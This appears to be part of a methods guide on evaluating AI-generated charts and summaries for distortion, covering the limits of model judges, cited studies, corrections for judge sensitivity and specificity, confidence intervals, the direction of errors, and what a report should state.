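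A judge can also flag the right chart for the wrong reason. In Misviz, o3 named exactly the right misleaders for only 59% of the misleading charts. Tonglet and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4.1's mistakes and found 14 came from misusing a definition, for example calling a chart "dual axis" because it had two lines. Another 10 came from measuring the size of bars or slices incorrectly. A fluent explanation doesn't help much either, because Blasilli and Angelini found that models explained their decisions in much the same way whether or not the chart was misleading.

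For charts drawn by code, a program that checks the axes by fixed rules is a useful complement. On charts that Tonglet and colleagues generated themselves, such a program caught only 52% of the misleading ones, because its rules covered half of the misleaders, but 99.7% of its flags were right. GPT-4.1 caught 77% and flagged about half of the sound charts. Its sensitivity had been 94% on the real charts, a good illustration of why each kind of rendering needs its own validation. (The 2026 version by Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues has 81,814 generated charts instead of 57,665, so these scores may have changed.)

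#### Judges that can read a chart but not assess it

A model that reads charts well isn't necessarily good at finding their flaws. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on a modified version of a standard chart-reading test. On most tasks, the models did better than members of the public had done on the original. For example, people had read a share from a stacked bar chart correctly 36% of the time, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 were right every time.

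The researchers then asked the same models to list the misleaders in 2,855 misleading charts and in 285 charts from which they had removed the misleading feature. On the 285 corrected charts, Claude named 250 misleaders that weren't supposed to be there, GPT-5.2 named 418, and Gemini named 625, more than two per chart. The most common false alarm across the three models was that something was too small. Some of these complaints may have been fair, since a corrected chart can still have small elements, but a tester who counted them as distortions would greatly overstate the distortion rate.

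The wording of the request can push a judge towards flagging too much or too little. Seto and colleagues gave the models a long list of possible misleaders, and Blasilli and Angelini told them that the chart might be misleading. *Making AI Agents Evaluate Misleading Charts without Nudging* (Panda, 2026), a small initial study, instead asked an AI agent to rate deliberately flawed charts for beauty and readability, without telling it to look for errors. Its ratings often stayed fairly high even when the axes or proportions were distorted. A chart with a truncated axis can still be attractive and easy to read, so a high quality score from a model is no evidence that a chart presents its data fairly.

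It is best to ask the judge a narrow question, such as "Does the vertical axis start at zero?", because it has a right answer and the tester can measure how often the judge gives it. A broad question such as "Is this chart misleading?" can lead the judge to report a problem where there is none.

#### Judges misled by the chart

A distortion can also mislead the model that is supposed to detect it. In *The Perils of Chart Deception*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) drew 800 pairs of charts, each pair showing the same data in an honest and a misleading version. They asked ten vision-language models (models that accept images as well as text) the same question about both versions, without hinting that anything was wrong. The models answered on a seven-point scale.

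Upside-down axes shifted the answers of all ten models by a statistically significant amount. Stretched or squashed charts did the same for nine models, and truncated axes for seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most robust, with significant shifts for three of the eight designs. It mentioned the upside-down axis in 79 of 100 cases, which none of the open models did.

A shift in answers is not quite the same as an error, because a model may misread the honest chart too. The follow-up by Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, therefore measures how much further from the correct answer the misleading version moves the model:

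deception score = average of (error on the misleading chart − error on the honest chart)

If the correct answer is 3 and a model answers 4 for the honest chart and 6 for the misleading one, its errors are 1 and 3, so its score for that pair is 3 − 1 = 2. Eight of the ten models in this second test averaged between about 2.0 and 2.6 on charts with upside-down axes, which is enough to turn a slight rise into a slight fall. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.18.

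The follow-up also tested a remedy in which one model writes out the chart's axes and data in a structured form, and a second answers the question using both this description and the picture. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this cut the overall score from 0.099 to 0.024. A tester checking a chart drawn by code can do better by giving the judge the table of plotted values, since the judge then doesn't have to extract anything.

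The newest model in any of these chart tests is GPT-5.4, from March 2026. Later models may well be better judges, and running the validation on them would show whether they are.

### What a correlation of 0.90 shows

Studies often justify their choice of judge by reporting how well its scores correlate with people's. Tang and colleagues did this for IGenBench, their test of AI infographics, where Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the yes/no questions. They reported a correlation of 0.90, which doesn't mean that the judge and the people agreed about 90% of the time.

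The researchers drew 100 samples of 25 items, averaged the judge's scores and the people's scores for each sample, and correlated the 100 pairs of averages. A high correlation doesn't show that the judge is right about individual items. If it wrongly passes two of the 25 items and wrongly fails two others, its average still matches the people's exactly. A judge that scored every sample ten points higher than people did would also have a perfect correlation of 1. The 100 samples came from the same pool of answers, so they are not 100 independent confirmations.

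An appendix to the same paper has the more useful figures. On single items, the judge disagreed with the human annotators on 12.1% of the questions about whether sizes and positions match the data, and most of these were errors it had missed. It disagreed on 2.5% of those about titles and on none of those about the order of the data. So the judge was weakest on the question that matters most for a distorted chart. (The main text calls the annotators experts, while the appendix describes three undergraduates in computer science.)

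Tang and colleagues also compared three judges on a sample of 30 infographics per image model. All three ranked the ten image models in nearly the same order, but their scores differed. For Nano Banana, an older Google model, Gemini passed 42% of the questions, GPT-5-mini 53% and GLM-4.5V 63%. Any of these judges would do for choosing between image models, but their error rates couldn't be trusted without a correction.

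### Correcting the rate

The judge's flags have two sources, which are distorted renderings that it catches and sound renderings that it wrongly flags:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 20% of the summaries and has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, then

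true rate = (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.60 = 16.7%

Of 1,000 summaries, about 167 are distorted, and the judge catches 117 of them. It also flags 83 of the 833 sound ones, for a total of 200 flags. The flagged rate is fairly close to the true rate only because the 50 missed distortions partly offset the 83 false alarms. Correcting the rate doesn't show which flags are false, so someone still has to check any summary that will be published.

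The correction makes the result less certain, because sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. If the judge checked N renderings, and the validation used n₁ distorted and n₀ sound ones, the 95% confidence interval is approximately the true rate t plus or minus

1.96 ÷ (Se + Sp − 1) × √( f(1 − f) ÷ N + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ n₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ n₁ )

where f is the flagged rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. With 1,000 summaries and 100 of each kind in the validation, the result is 16.7 ± 9.5%, or about 7% to 26%. Someone who ignored the validation would have reported 20% with an interval of only about 18% to 23%.

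Most of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of the judge's specificity, since sound summaries are far more common than distorted ones. Validating the judge on 400 sound summaries instead of 100 narrows the interval to 16.7 ± 6.3%. This is a better use of time than having the judge check thousands more summaries.

The corrected rate is unreliable when the judge is inaccurate. On the COVID-19 posts, GPT-5.4's sensitivity and specificity add up to only about 1.2. The formula divides by that sum minus one, or about 0.2, so an error of one point in the flagged rate becomes an error of about five points in the corrected rate. A negative result means the judge flagged fewer renderings than its false-alarm rate alone would produce. This can happen by chance when the true rate is near zero, but it may also mean that the validation sample was unlike the renderings in the test.

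The same correction applies when measuring how a request to persuade changes the distortion rate. If the judge flags 20% of neutral summaries and 26% of persuasive ones, and is equally accurate on both, the real difference is 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 percentage points, because the judge's errors shrink the measured difference. But a confident tone might itself make the judge flag fewer summaries, or more. The tester should therefore measure the judge's accuracy separately on neutral and persuasive summaries and correct each rate before subtracting.

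### From claims to renderings

A low error rate per claim can still leave most renderings with an error. If each claim has the same chance e of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the share of renderings with at least one error among n claims is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate per claim | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

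IGenBench can be used to check the assumption that errors are independent. It averages 8.77 questions per infographic, and the best image model failed 10% of all questions. If errors were independent, 1 − 0.9^8.77 = 60% of the model's infographics would have at least one failure, but only 51% did.

The errors therefore cluster in some infographics. The model failed 10% of the 8.77 questions per infographic, or 0.88 on average. Since about half of the infographics had no errors, the others had about 1.7 each, compared with 1.5 if errors were independent. Some designs are harder than others, and one mistake can cause several failures. For example, an extra bubble can make both the count and the order wrong.

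Because of this clustering, neither rate can replace the other. If ten summaries contain ten claims each, the per-claim rate is 10% whether every summary has one error or one summary has all ten. But no summary is fit to publish in the first case, while nine are in the second. Clustering also makes 1,000 claims from 100 summaries weaker evidence than 1,000 claims from separate summaries. To get a confidence interval for the per-claim rate that accounts for this, the tester can repeatedly resample whole summaries, with all their claims, and see how much the rate varies.

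The judge's false alarms add up in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of correct claims and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one claim in about 18% of error-free summaries with ten claims. Its specificity can then be 0.98 per claim but only about 0.82 per summary, so the tester has to validate the judge on the same unit, claim or summary, as the rate being corrected.

### The direction of error

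A plain error count doesn't distinguish a summary that doubles a drug's benefit from one that halves it. The tester can tell them apart by the direction recorded for each distortion.

Suppose the tester finds 40 distortions, of which 31 strengthen the message and 9 weaken it. If each direction were equally likely, the split would resemble 40 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of 31 or more heads is the number of sequences with that many heads divided by all 2⁴⁰ possible sequences, or about 0.034%. Nine or fewer heads is equally likely, so the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is about 0.07%. The observed share of distortions that strengthen the message is 78%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 88%.

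This result shows whether the errors lean in one direction, which the error rate can't show. Two models may each distort 40 claims. If one overstates a treatment's benefit in 20 of them and understates it in the other 20, the errors will partly cancel out for someone who reads many of its summaries. If the other model overstates the benefit in 31 and understates it in 9, its readers will tend to believe that treatments work better than they do, and reading more of its summaries won't correct that. Checking numbers more carefully may be enough to fix the first model, but the second may need a different prompt or have to be replaced.

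An uneven split still doesn't prove that the model is biased towards the message, because some distortions nearly always go one way. Leaving out a confidence interval, for example, nearly always makes a finding seem firmer, so a model that shortened everything indiscriminately would seem to exaggerate. One way to allow for this is to compare the split with the one for neutral summaries of the same records. If 75% of distortions strengthen the message in neutral summaries and 78% do in persuasive ones, asking the model to persuade has changed the direction of the distortions very little, although it may have increased their number.

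The judge can create a false pattern too. If it catches 90% of the errors that strengthen a message but only 45% of those that weaken it, an even split between the two will look like two to one. The planted errors should therefore go in both directions. Errors in one summary often share a cause, so it is safest to count only one distortion per summary, such as the most serious.

Severity should be recorded separately from direction, because the direction of an error doesn't show its size. Nine errors that completely hide a drug's benefit could do more harm than 31 that round 30% up to a third. A simple scale is enough for most tests: a distortion is serious if it could change what the intended reader does, moderate if it changes how large the effect seems, and minor otherwise. Graders should not know which model or request produced the text.

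### What a report must state

A distortion rate applies to particular models on particular dates, and published evaluations are often vague about both. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluate language models. Of those with full text available, only 18.4% gave the date of the test. Among full texts on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether extended reasoning was on.

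The models were usually behind the best available when the researchers tested them. The median gap was 10.45 points on an index of general ability by the research group Epoch AI, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. For most papers, the auditors had to estimate the test date. Among the 746 papers that gave the date and whose models had a score, the gap was only 3.52 points. This may be because authors who report dates also choose better models, or because the estimated dates are often too late. The conclusions in about half of the abstracts were about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

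Publication adds a further delay. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies and found that the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. Only seven studies identified the exact version of a model, and only three repeated any of their tests on a successor. Iacono chose the 40 studies for variety, so the figures don't describe the whole field. But the delay is clear in the follow-up on misleading charts, which in 2026 still tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

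An old result supports only a claim about the model tested and the date of the test. Iacono contrasts "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" with "Large language models achieve 68%". If the test was sound, the first sentence will always be true, but the second can become false with the next release. A model's error rate may change within months, but the finding that people overestimate how likely a "common" side effect is should last longer because it doesn't depend on any model.

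Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting which model researchers tested and how they set it up. A report on distortion also has to describe the records, the judge and the errors. Here is what it should contain, with invented details for a test on drug trials:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Exact version, settings and access route; tested 1 to 3 December 2026 |
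| Prompts | Full text of the neutral and persuasive requests |
| Sampling | 1,000 trial reports drawn at random from a public register; one summary each; none discarded |
| Reference entries | All 1,000, written before the summaries, with permitted rounding and intended readers |
| Judge | Version and prompt; caught 70 of 100 planted errors and wrongly flagged 10 of 100 sound summaries |
| Rate per rendering | 20% flagged; 16.7% after correction (95% interval 7 to 26%) |
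| Rate per claim | 3% after correction (1 to 5%), with about eight claims per summary |
| Severity | Of 40 distortions confirmed by hand, 12 serious, 18 moderate and 10 minor |
| Direction | 31 of the 40 strengthened the message (78%, interval 62 to 88%) |

The tester should publish the reference entries and the hand-labelled sample with the results, unless the records are confidential. Anyone can then repeat the test when a new model comes out, without writing a thousand entries again. If the judge has also changed, they need to measure its sensitivity and specificity again, because a new version may raise more false alarms even if it catches more errors.
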